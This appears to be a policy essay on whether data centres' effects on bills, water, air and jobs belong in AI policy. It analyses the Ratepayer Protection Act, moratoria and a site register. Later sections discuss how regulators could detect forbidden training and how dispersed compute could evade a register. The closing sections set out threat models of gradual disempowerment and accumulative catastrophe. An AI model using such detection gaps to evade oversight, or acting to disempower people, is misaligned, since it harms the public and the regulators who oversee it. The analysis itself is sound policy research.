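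Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* that an oil company can use AI as easily as a wind farm can. They cite an industry estimate that AI and digital tools can cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10% to 20%, and cheaper oil leads people to burn more of it. This is a *rebound effect*, in which greater efficiency lowers a price and the extra demand cancels some or all of the saving.

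Luna Carmeno and colleagues classed 82% of studies on AI and the environment as positive. That share may overstate the benefits, because 58% of the studies looked at particular applications, such as smart grids, and 92% of those were positive. Many of these applications were designed to help the environment. Only 11% of the literature considered effects on the wider system, such as rebound, where efficiency gains lead to more total consumption. Of those studies, 53% were positive.

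### Jobs

The jobs that AI has displaced are much harder to count, because several things happened to white-collar work at once. Many technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, from near zero to above 5% by mid-2023, which makes firms cautious about hiring. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while rates were still rising. Hiring would probably have fallen after 2022 even without AI, so a study needs to compare people whom AI affects with similar people whom it does not.

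Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared the more and less exposed occupations inside the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of anything that hits a whole firm, such as higher borrowing costs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it remained when the economists excluded technology firms.

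The comparison cannot remove a shock that hits one kind of worker within a firm. A company that hired too many junior programmers in 2021 would stop hiring programmers and keep hiring warehouse staff, and in the data this would look just like an effect of AI. The decline also starts very soon after ChatGPT appeared, before most firms were using it much.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but that their earnings and hours did not change. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects on either larger than 1%. The paper uses surveys from 2023 and 2024 of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, linked to official records of pay and hours that are better than any American equivalent. But the sample included only people who had jobs when they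 answered, so a firm that kept its staff and stopped hiring would barely affect the results. The data also stop in 2024, and findings from Denmark, a small country with its own labour market, may not apply elsewhere.

Two other studies suggest that any effects on jobs are most likely to appear in recruitment. Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings found in 2025 that the mix of occupations in the US workforce was changing slightly faster than in earlier waves of technology. But the acceleration had begun before ChatGPT's release, and they saw no discernible disruption 33 months after it. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) that unemployment had not risen systematically among the most exposed workers. They did find that young people were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a new job in an exposed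 occupation, a result that only just reached statistical significance.

The largest number comes from a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. Axios covered the report in "1m+ missing jobs" (November 2026). The researchers found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from people firms never hired, and the researchers named AI as a possible cause.

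This method compares employment only with its own past, so it can measure a gap but not identify the cause. It does weaken the rival explanation that firms merely hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, because that correction should have returned employment to the old trend, and employment has fallen well below it. High interest rates could still explain the gap, since expensive credit also discourages hiring. A decade of cheap borrowing may have inflated the trend itself.

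Even a minority share would be large next to the other effects. Suppose that AI caused a third of the gap and that the missing jobs would have paid $80,000 a year. The lost pay would come to $40 billion annually, more than four times what PJM's monitor attributed to data centres in its auction. Most of those people will have found other work, so the true loss is smaller, but it is also likely to grow with what AI can do. (Some writers fear mass job loss for a further reason, that people whose work nobody needs may lose their influence over society.)

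### Which figures are firm

Analysts know the electricity totals well, and the 2030 projections have barely changed in a year and a half, although nobody outside the companies can say exactly how much of the load is AI. The rise in PJM's capacity costs is also documented, and the estimate by PJM's market monitor of how much data centres contributed is detailed enough for others to check. Emissions can be calculated from electricity use and the fuel mix, so the tonnage is fairly certain, but nobody knows the net effect on the climate once savings and rebound effects are included.

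People disagree about AI's water use mostly because they argue about the national total, which is small on any reasonable count, rather than local use, which is sometimes large. Companies or towns often withhold the local figures. The chemistry of air pollution from on-site turbines is well understood, but the pollution is poorly measured where people live. There is fairly good evidence that firms have hired fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI, but AI could have caused most of that decline or very little of it.

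Premise (1) therefore holds for electricity bills where supply is tight, for air quality near turbines, and for water in a minority of dry or small places. It probably holds for jobs, which may turn out to be the largest effect and are the hardest to attribute to AI. It does not hold for national water use or for the energy used to answer a chatbot question.

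## Whether these effects need AI policy or existing law

Premise (2) of the case for broad scope is that AI policy is the right place for the wider effects. People who dispute it point out that a substation costs the same whatever the electricity is for. Its defenders reply that AI is the reason companies need so many substations at once. Both are correct, so the dispute depends on what makes a harm a matter for AI policy. Four criteria are plausible:

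- *cause*: AI causes the harm;
- *capability*: the harm comes from what models can do, as opposed to the resources that go into them;
- *legal gap*: existing law cannot reach it;
- *expertise*: fixing it takes knowledge of AI.

A model that helps someone make a pathogen meets all four criteria. Criminal law already forbids biological weapons, but it punishes the person who makes one and does little about the model's developer beforehand. The wider effects meet only some of the criteria.

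### Three hard cases

Suppose two companies build identical data centres in the same town, one to train AI models and the other to stream video. Each draws 200 megawatts and needs a new substation. The two sites have the same effects on bills, water and noise, but under the cause criterion only the AI site is a matter for AI policy. A law that followed this criterion could charge the AI company for its substation and let the streaming company pass the cost of its own on to households. It would also be hard to enforce, because a cloud company can run both kinds of work in one building and change the mix from day to day.

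The capability criterion leaves both sites out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six risks from a hazard, through an event, to the resulting harm. In the biological case the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities. In the environmental case it is energy-intensive data centres, and Chin notes that this hazard "is not tied to AI model capabilities". The paper lists more efficient training and buildings, clean power and carbon removal as remedies. Testing a model before release, which is central to frontier safety policy, would not provide information about its owner's substation. Supporters of broad scope can also cite the paper, because it counts environmental harm among the catastrophic risks of AI on the grounds that rising emissions could speed up climate change. But data centres produce a small share of the world's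 emissions, and a policy aimed at them alone could not prevent that catastrophe.

Expertise in AI would give a regulator a small reason to treat the two sites differently. A training run can save its progress, stop for an hour when electricity is short and then resume, whereas a video service that stops loses its viewers. A regulator who knew this could demand more flexibility from the AI site. But it would be simpler to offer a faster or cheaper connection to any customer that agrees to go without power at peak times. The operators know their own workloads and can decide whether to accept.

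The case for the cause criterion is stronger than the town example suggests. AI accounts for most of the expected growth in data centres, so anyone who wants less growth has a reason to limit AI in particular. In the working paper *Information is Physical*, Şimşek wants policymakers to ask whether each major AI application is worth the environmental damage it does, and suggests reserving some computing capacity for certified public-interest uses. Officials would need to know a lot about AI to do this. But the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) for making it easier for every project, including hospitals and housing, to connect to the grid, instead of restricting one category of demand.

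People disagree about whether a government should judge what electricity is used for. Utility regulators mostly don't. They set a factory's rate by what it costs to serve, whether it makes medicine or toys. If that is the right approach, the same rule should cover data centres whether or not they run AI.

The next case concerns two invoice clerks. An AI agent replaces one of them, and an ordinary accounting package replaces the other. Capability now points towards AI policy, since the first clerk lost the job because of what a model can do. But the clerks have the same rent to pay, and relief that depended on the cause would treat them differently for no good reason. The United States has tried something similar. Trade Adjustment Assistance gave retraining and longer benefits to workers who lost their jobs to imports, but a worker whose employer bought a machine got only ordinary unemployment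 insurance. (The programme stopped taking new applicants in 2022.)

Knowledge of AI is still useful for helping workers who lose their jobs. When accounting software replaces a clerk's work, the clerk can move to a related job, such as payroll or customer service. A general-purpose model may take over those jobs at about the same time, so officials would have to follow what the models can do to estimate how many clerks will need help and how soon.

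The last case is a gas turbine that runs without a permit beside an AI data centre, as campaigners alleged of xAI's turbines in Memphis. AI is the cause, but the case meets none of the other criteria for AI policy. Existing law already requires a permit, and an air-quality inspector can enforce that requirement without knowing anything about AI. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center gave notice, on behalf of the civil rights group NAACP, that it would sue xAI under the Clean Air Act, which long predates the company. The problem was enforcement, because officials were slow to check whether the local permit exemption applied.

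Supporters of broad scope can still point to the Climate and Community Institute's *AI First*, an advocacy report, which argues that the US government has made the AI race a national priority and, for its sake, dismantled environmental protections and selectively declined to regulate fossil-fuel power plants. If so, a government's AI strategy affects whether anyone inspects the turbine, and opponents of the turbine have to contest that strategy. That is a good reason to discuss turbines in debates about AI, but not to put rules for turbines in an AI statute, since repealing the exemption would be enough.

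Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, respond to the general objection behind these cases. They want audits, impact assessments and certificates for AI systems to cover the supply chain, including mining, data labelling and the energy used in training. They accept that many of these harms "are not unique to AI", since making laptops causes them too, but call the objection misguided. They think the overlap is a reason to see AI in a wider context and to adapt the checks that other industries already use. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI companies can ignore their suppliers, but it gives less support to premise (2), because adapting other industries' checks is close to what supporters of separate tracks recommend.

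Of the four criteria, legal gap and expertise are the most useful, because they help show what a new law would have to do and who could enforce it. Cause mainly helps to decide whom to blame, and capability roughly indicates when officials will need expertise.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Congress has come close to passing a law on data centres that does not depend on the concept of AI. Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, on 18 June 2026. It would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), which sets federal standards for electricity and requires state regulators to consider each one and decide whether to adopt it. The bill would add a standard for "large-load" customers, such as data centres.

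The committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), divides the standard into two parts. First, a utility must set a large-load customer's rate to recover the full incremental cost of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade needed to serve that customer, even if the customer later cancels or leaves. Second, before building the upgrade, the utility must obtain financial assurances or contributions from the customer to cover the cost. In the earlier substation example, the data centre would pay the whole cost, even if it closed.

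As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) defined a large-load customer as one with a new non-residential contract for a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more at one site or campus. That would have included a big enough aluminium smelter. The House Energy and Commerce Committee then limited the definition to facilities that use electricity primarily for data storage and computation, and approved the bill 52 to 0. According to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026), groups representing other large users, including the American Iron and Steel Institute, dropped their objections after the definition changed.

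The final definition therefore covers computing but not steel, and it treats both data centres in the town example alike. This narrowing is hard to justify given the bill's purpose, since a steel mill that needs a new substation raises the same question of who pays. But even the narrower definition does not mention AI, and a regulator could apply it using a building's metered electricity use and a description of the building.

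State regulators, and utilities that no state regulates, would have one year from enactment to open a proceeding or set a hearing date and two years to reach a decision. They could decide against the standard. The bill exempts a utility if, before enactment, any of three things had happened in its state:

- the state had implemented the standard or a comparable one for that utility;
- the regulator had held a proceeding to consider one;
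- the legislature had voted on one.

The exemptions apply whether or not the earlier proceeding or vote led to adoption, so a legislature that had voted down a comparable standard would have exempted its utilities. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, a newsletter on the politics of AI, suspects that this exempts many of the utilities that serve the most data centres, because state regulators have spent two years on such cases. Where nobody has considered a comparable standard, the bill would force a decision by a fixed date.

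The House passed the bill by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September 2026, while Congress was arguing over frontier safety. Saunders observes that a household can see how the cost of a substation affects it without having a view on superintelligence. The bill's supporters still presented it as a response to AI. In *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), published by his office, Speaker Mike Johnson said that "AI companies" had a serious responsibility to be good neighbours and that families should not pay for AI infrastructure. Whether the bill counts as AI policy depends on whether it is classified by its supporters' speeches or its text.

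The Senate blocked the bill twice. On 17 September Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked the Senate to pass it without a vote, and Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected. Heinrich wanted a mandatory rule, and a Republican then blocked Heinrich's own bill (Roll Call, *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate*, 2026). On 30 September a motion to take up the House bill got 57 of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats Hassan, Klobuchar, Ossoff and Warnock voted for it (Roll Call, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*, 2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless", and John Thune, the Republican leader, accused Democrats of denying Republicans a win before the election. The bill was still not law on 10 October (Jones, *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions*, 2026), and it will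 lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### What the bill leaves undone

The bill might change little even if the Senate passed it. Analysts cited in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) expected it to "largely reinforce" states' existing move toward special rates for large customers. Saunders sees some value in requiring regulators to consider the standard, because they can reject it only in writing, after a proceeding in which residents can challenge the utility's figures.

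Even if a regulator adopted the standard in full, it would miss several effects. It covers only new contracts, so existing data centres would keep their terms. A developer could put 90 megawatts on each of two sites and stay below the threshold. The standard applies only to the cost of upgrades, so it would not address capacity prices like PJM's. It also doesn't cover a data centre that burns gas on site instead of buying electricity from a utility, and by making the grid more expensive for developers, it might lead a few more of them to do this.

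Heinrich also wanted Congress to make developers consult communities, conserve water and adopt clean energy and storage. His alternative, the GRID Savings Act, is narrower. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay* describes it as holding the biggest new users to rules that have applied to new power plants for two decades. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge* notes that the act covers only transmission, while the House bill also covers generation and local distribution. It also says the act would reopen difficult questions about federal and state authority. The two sides in the Senate therefore disagreed about how binding the rule should be and who should apply it, but both proposed energy legislation.

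### The case that existing law is enough

Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, ask "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" Writing after a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, they call mass panic the most hostile setting for sound policy. They suggest that the leading labs' heavy spending may explain the calls to slow down better than safety concerns do, and describe the labs' plans to coordinate as "cartelization", which competition law exists to prevent. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, makes a libertarian case for using existing law, written for the Foundation for Economic Education. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar point in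 2023 when she declared that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

Wimbish and Dayen mainly target the alarm over extinction, but their question has more force when applied to the wider effects, because public bodies already have the relevant powers. State regulators can put data centres on their own rate schedule, as the AI Now Institute's *Ratepayer Protections* recommends. It gives the example of Oregon, where large industrial users paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and households about 20 before a proposed new schedule. The difference overstates any subsidy, since large customers supplied at high voltage cost less to serve per kilowatt-hour. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets, used its existing powers to order six regional grid operators to propose changes to the way they connect large users.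 Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, told reporters that this made action by Congress less urgent, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, wanted Congress to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act before allowing any more data centres.

"Existing law" can mean the current statutes or the existing fields of law, which legislators may amend. Texas took the second route in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which amended utility law. It requires the state's utility commission to ensure that large customers contribute to the cost of connecting them to the grid, whereas H.R. 9340 would only direct regulators to consider this.

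### Replies to the existing-law case

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, reject the first meaning. They argue that governments build up "regulatory debt" when they apply laws written for other industries and purposes instead of passing suitable ones, much as programmers build up technical debt when each quick fix makes the next change harder. They want Congress to rework the whole system and create a new expert agency. Their examples are data, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, which federal law has largely left alone. The argument fits electricity poorly, because states have had utility commissions for about a century.

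Existing law is also weak on disclosure, which does bear on the wider effects. The consumer group Public Citizen reports that non-disclosure agreements keep residents out of the process until projects are nearly settled. It wants states and towns to consider moratoria until operators reveal who they are, how much water they expect to use and where their power will come from. Şimşek complains that the makers of most recent commercial frontier models do not publish the models' energy use. A town needs to know what a building will consume, whatever model runs inside it, and that is a matter for planning law. Estimating AI's share of the national load requires figures from developers, and AI law is a sensible place to ask for them. The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to record the models' known or estimated energy consumption and give it to regulators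 on request.

Regulation can also be slower than construction. xAI says it built the first stage of its Memphis supercomputer in 122 days, while H.R. 9340 would give a regulator two years to decide on a standard. Utility law also assumes that a utility must build enough to meet whatever demand arises. Inside Climate News' *To Handle Data Centers, the Electricity System May Need New Rules* quotes the legal scholar Dave Owen, who doubts this will work for huge data centres that may never open or may use much less power than they request. Dropping the assumption would be a major reform, but electricity lawyers would have to write it.

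The effects also extend beyond the jurisdictions of the bodies responsible for them. WilmerHale's *State Regulation of Data Centers* counts over 200 state bills in 2025 on energy, water, zoning, labour and security, in the absence of comprehensive federal oversight. OK Energy Today's *Colorado fails in data center bill* (2026) reports that Oklahoma enacted a ratepayer law in spring 2026 while Colorado's bill failed. NRDC's *Lawmakers Fail to Pass POWER Act While Continuing Big Tech Tax Incentives* reports that Illinois legislators also ended their session without passing a bill on energy and water costs. A developer can choose among states, and a strict rule in one state does not change the capacity price its customers share with a dozen others. This is a strong argument for federal law, but it supports a role for FERC, which already regulates the capacity auctions, as much as one for an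 AI agency.

Most of these replies support new law on electricity, water and planning. Reporting on the energy use of models is the main exception. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) asks which layers of the AI industry warrant regulation as utilities and which tools of utility law suit each. Under that approach, existing utility law would expand to cover AI companies.

### Jobs that nobody offers

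Employment is different, because the evidence so far points mainly to firms hiring fewer people, and American labour law is about people who had a job. Unemployment insurance pays workers who lose their jobs through no fault of their own and who earned enough in the past year or so. A graduate who cannot find a first job has no claim. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, which usually means at least 50 jobs at one site. If an accounts department shrinks from 200 people to 120 over three years because managers do not replace those who leave, the employer does not have to give notice.

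Missing jobs therefore meet both the legal-gap criterion and the capability criterion. In Chin's account of gradual loss of control, AI with general capabilities displaces human labour, and people lose their autonomy as a result. This is the only wider effect that is also a step towards a catastrophe caused by models themselves. Chin also explains that control at the source is difficult because customers want the same capability that displaces clerks. Much of the work therefore has to happen later, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

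Much of the support for people who can't find work because of AI needs no AI law. Britain pays Universal Credit to people on low incomes whether or not they have ever worked. An American equivalent, or subsidies for employers who take on first-time workers, would help new graduates regardless of why firms had stopped hiring. But such schemes don't show how many people AI will affect, and ordinary labour statistics can't either, because they don't record vacancies that firms never advertise.

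Hawley and the Democratic senator Mark Warner proposed a partial remedy in November 2025. Their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make large employers report to the Department of Labor the layoffs they attribute to AI and the positions they have decided not to fill because of it. The reports would depend on employers' own explanations, which may be unreliable. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway to please investors, or avoid mentioning AI so as not to upset staff and customers. Officials could check the claims against payroll records and tests of what the models can do, but they would need people who understand both.

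## Whether the two kinds of harm share causes

Premise (3) of the case for broad scope is that the wider effects share causes with catastrophic risk. Some people mean that governments can control both at the same point, because frontier models and the complaints in Howell Township both depend on large data centres. Others mean that slow harms such as job loss can add up to a catastrophe, so a policy on catastrophic risk that ignored them would be incomplete. Either claim could be true without the other. The data centre used for a training run may also dry up local wells without this ever leading to a catastrophe, and job loss might end in catastrophe without depending much on any particular data centre.

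### The hurry to build

Haste contributes to both kinds of harm. *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment think tank on where companies will want to build, estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, over 5% of its total value. A company should therefore be willing to pay at least double the usual American power price to open a year sooner, which helps to explain why xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis. Brauner and Chan blamed similar competitive pressure for the hurried release of Microsoft's chatbot.

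But the remedy for one harm may do nothing about the other. The hypothetical data centre in the substation example uses 2 TWh a year, so it needs a capacity of about 300 megawatts. If the cost of delay grows with size, opening a year late would cost it around $1.5 billion, while its substation costs $12 million a year. Making the company pay for the substation would be fair to its neighbours, but it would hardly affect when the data centre opens, and the race between AI companies would go on as before.

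### What each regulator would want to know

Data centers that train frontier models are hard to hide. The largest need as much power as a city. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph removes it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, runs an online explorer called *AI data centers*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates each site's power from official documents, company disclosures, satellite images of construction and models of the cooling.

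A site's power supply also limits how much training it can do. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps a third of that in a real training run. With its share of the servers and cooling, it needs about 1.4 kilowatts. A 100-megawatt site can therefore power about 71,000 of these chips, which would pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in seven weeks. A 20-megawatt site would take eight months. Newer chips do more per watt, so the times are now shorter, but a safety regulator who knew only the size of each grid connection could still rule out most buildings as sites for such training.

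Some measures on local effects already use thresholds in this range. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* gives 20 megawatts as the threshold in the federal moratorium bill and 50 megawatts in New York's one-year pause on environmental permits, which the governor ordered in July 2026. However, the two kinds of regulator need only some of the same information.

| Information | Utility, water or planning regulator | Frontier safety regulator |
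|---|---|---|
| Operator, address and opening date | needs it | needs it |
| Peak power | needs it, to plan the grid | needs it, as a limit on compute |
| Power use hour by hour | needs it, to set rates | useful as a clue |
| Number and type of chips | little use | needs it |
| Water source and summer demand | needs it | no use |
| Turbine emissions and noise | needs it | no use |
| What the chips are computing | little use | needs it |
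| Results of tests on the models | no use | needs it |

Hourly power use is a weak clue to whether a data center is training a model or answering users. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks, while demand for chatbot answers rises and falls with users' waking hours. But an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work.

The two regulators also need the information at different times. A town wants public figures before it approves a building. Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* explains that New York has given its officials up to a year to decide how to measure data centres' effects, because site-level figures on water and energy are often missing or inconsistent. A safety regulator wants figures while the machines are running, and would keep many of them confidential because a list of chips and their locations would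 help thieves. Unlike a water utility, which cares about one address, the safety regulator also cares about everything a company owns, because a company can link several campuses for one training run.

A public register of large sites, listing each one's operator, location, opening date and power use, would help address both local harms and catastrophic risk. It would be cheap because utilities already hold most of the data. Checking that a site was not training a forbidden model would take much more work. Inspectors might measure the traffic between chips, which is much heavier in training than in answering users, or rerun a random sample of the operator's logged work. These checks would not tell neighbours whether a site was affecting their wells. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) profiles a small group of engineers working on technology that could make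 a slowdown possible.

### Training and everyday use

Many supporters of broad scope want to limit data centre construction as well as report on it. Whether this reduces catastrophic risk depends partly on which data centres the limits stop. Masley argues that dangerous capabilities mostly appear in frontier training, which happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and knows of none that has been successfully blocked. Training sites need power and empty land, so companies often put them far from anyone who would object, though the Colossus site in Memphis is an exception. Most of the data centres that residents stop would have been used to answer users' requests. Stopping them makes chatbots slower and more expensive but leaves training mostly unaffected, so the models keep improving while the public has less experience of what they can do.

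Training and use are less separate than this suggests. Companies pay for training partly with revenue from users. Much recent training also consists of having a model attempt millions of problems, which takes the same kind of computing as answering questions, and rewarding the successful attempts. Some catastrophic risks come from running a model rather than training it. A thousand copies of an agent looking for software flaws are more dangerous than one, and they need a thousand times as much compute. Limiting everyday computing would therefore reduce some catastrophic risk, but a general shortage is an imprecise way to do it, since a company could still give its most dangerous uses priority.

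### How long a state ban delays AI

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that a one-year state ban on data centres would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley, who cites the estimate, says it assumes companies build none of the blocked data centres elsewhere. He does not show the calculation, but a simple model shows what assumptions would produce such a small number.

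Suppose that AI progress depends only on the world's total AI computing capacity, and that this doubles every ten months. (Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single site has doubled at that rate since mid-2024.) Over a year, capacity grows by a factor of 2^(12/10), or about 2.3, so about 56% of the capacity at the end of the year is new. If a state would have hosted a share *s* of the new capacity, and the ban stops all of it, the world ends the year with a fraction 0.56*s* less than it would have had. The delay is the time that growth takes to close the gap:

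delay = 10 months × log₂(1 / (1 − 0.56*s*))

| State's share of the world's new AI capacity | Delay if nothing moves elsewhere | Delay if companies build 90% of it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 hours | about 35 minutes |
| 1% | 2.5 days | 6 hours |
| 10% | 25 days | 2.5 days |

In this model, a ban causes a delay of 5 to 10 hours if the state has 0.08% to 0.17% of the new capacity, which is a small share. If the United States gets half of the world's new capacity, the average state gets 1%, and a ban there causes a delay of two and a half days. In a state with 10%, the delay is more than three weeks. Narayanan's figure therefore looks too low for the most important states, unless something else shrinks the effect.

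A ban on new permits would probably delay AI progress by less than 25 days. Better algorithms account for part of that progress, a company short of chips can limit its users' access to protect its training runs, and buildings already under construction would be unaffected. Even 25 days is short compared with the two years that H.R. 9340 would give a state regulator to decide on an electricity rate, so the ban would add very little time for safety research or legislation.

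### Where the blocked data centres go

Supporters and critics of moratoria largely agree that developers who face opposition in one place move to another. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes developers who respond to local opposition by choosing nearby districts with weaker protections, including one who met resistance in Memphis and moved the project across the state line. Masley notes that when one county rejects a data centre, others are usually competing for it. AI Now concludes that the ban must be national, while Masley concludes that local bans do little for safety.

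States differ in how much they could slow construction. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, a post on an economics blog, argues that a few state bans would not affect AI progress, because AI does not depend on where its computers are. It says new industries turned away by states like New York have long gone to states like Texas. But in August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered regulators to freeze approvals for data centres seeking grid connections until the state completes an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). If the freeze lasts, some developers may generate their own power on site, which would weaken the freeze's effect on AI and expose more neighbours to turbine exhaust.

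Moving can also make a safety regulator's work harder. Masley calls it lucky that frontier models currently need a small number of huge, hot campuses, since outsiders can find them. Pressure to spread the computing across smaller buildings would make it harder to find. For example, a moratorium that starts at 20 megawatts gives a developer a reason to build six sites of 17 megawatts instead of one of 100, and a register with the same threshold would miss all six. A limit on construction can therefore damage the reporting that both regulators want, so a government that wanted both the moratorium and the register would need a much lower threshold for the register. Companies would still need a strong reason to scatter their largest training runs, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and training across distant sites is slower.

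### A national halt

Masley makes an exception for a national moratorium, which Masley thinks might be good policy if combined with strict export controls to limit China's ability to catch up. The model above supports treating it differently. If the United States would have hosted half of the new capacity and none of it moved abroad, a one-year halt would delay progress by nearly five months.

Without export controls, much of the building would probably go abroad. The Carnegie Endowment ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most attractive countries for data centres. With a one-year delay, the United States falls to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so an export ban could keep much of the construction from moving to other countries. The federal moratorium bill contains a clause on exports. The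 controls would have to cover allies as well as rivals, since Finland and Canada are among the countries that would overtake the United States.

Existing data centres would keep running during a halt on building new ones. Companies could spend the construction money on better algorithms, and stockpile chips and power equipment to build very quickly when the halt ended. AI capabilities might then jump before anyone had prepared. Others reply that a compute shortage would also slow work on algorithms, because many of the experiments behind it need a lot of compute. How much it would slow that work is uncertain, and the case for a halt depends more on this than on how many buildings it stops. The case also depends on what people do with the time. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) proposed a halt that would last until Congress passed legislation to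 protect the public from AI's dangers.

Chips may be a better target than buildings. Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, reads the November elections as a demand for a pause on AI itself, and argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that "we can stop AI, but we need to target the chips". Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a limit on their output would bind a developer in Finland as much as one in Texas. It would reduce the wider effects only indirectly, by reducing the number of data centres, and would not stop anyone from building one in a town short of water. Planning law can prevent that, but it has no effect on the total amount of compute.

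### Slow harms that add up

Under SB 53, a catastrophe has to come from a single incident, but some researchers think the worst outcome might not. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the familiar scenario, in which a superhuman system abruptly takes over, *decisive* risk. In *accumulative* risk, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse.

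Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar idea into three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct harms.
- These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The total will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

Bales's list of harms includes lower wages and higher unemployment, along with disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, weapons and accidents. Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely, just as NASA studies how a mission could fail without expecting it to.

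If harms make each other worse, preventing one of them is worth more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mass unemployment alone would do 2 units of harm and disinformation alone 1, but that together they would do 8, because people who have lost their income are more likely to believe that a conspiracy took it. Preventing unemployment would then avoid 7 units of harm, and preventing disinformation would avoid 6. A supporter of broad scope can fairly say that a jobs policy is worth far more than the 2 units a study of unemployment alone would find. But adding the two benefits gives 13 units when there were only 8 to prevent, so anyone who totals the benefits of several policies this way will count some of them twice.

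Bales assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change is slow enough for people to respond, and that AI agents do not pursue their goals without limit. People who expect AI to overtake human experts within a few years, and then to improve even faster, will doubt that change will be slow enough. They would probably expect a sudden loss of control before the slow harms had time to add up. People who expect AI to spread gradually over decades have more reason to worry about the slow route. This disagreement about speed affects premise (3) more than any disagreement about how the harms interact does.

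### From lost jobs to lost influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, give the fullest account of how job loss could lead to catastrophe. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system rebelling. Applied to jobs, the argument has five steps.

1. AI does most work better or more cheaply than people, and employers stop needing people.
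2. Most income goes to the owners of AI systems, and governments collect most of their tax from them.
3. Companies and governments therefore depend less on ordinary people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
4. Because they need people less, these institutions serve them less.
5. People cannot reverse this, because voting, strikes and public debate have lost their force as well.

The evidence on displacement so far covers only a small part of step 1. Even if AI had caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, that would be about 1% of American employment. The rest of the step is a forecast of what AI will be able to do and how cheaply.

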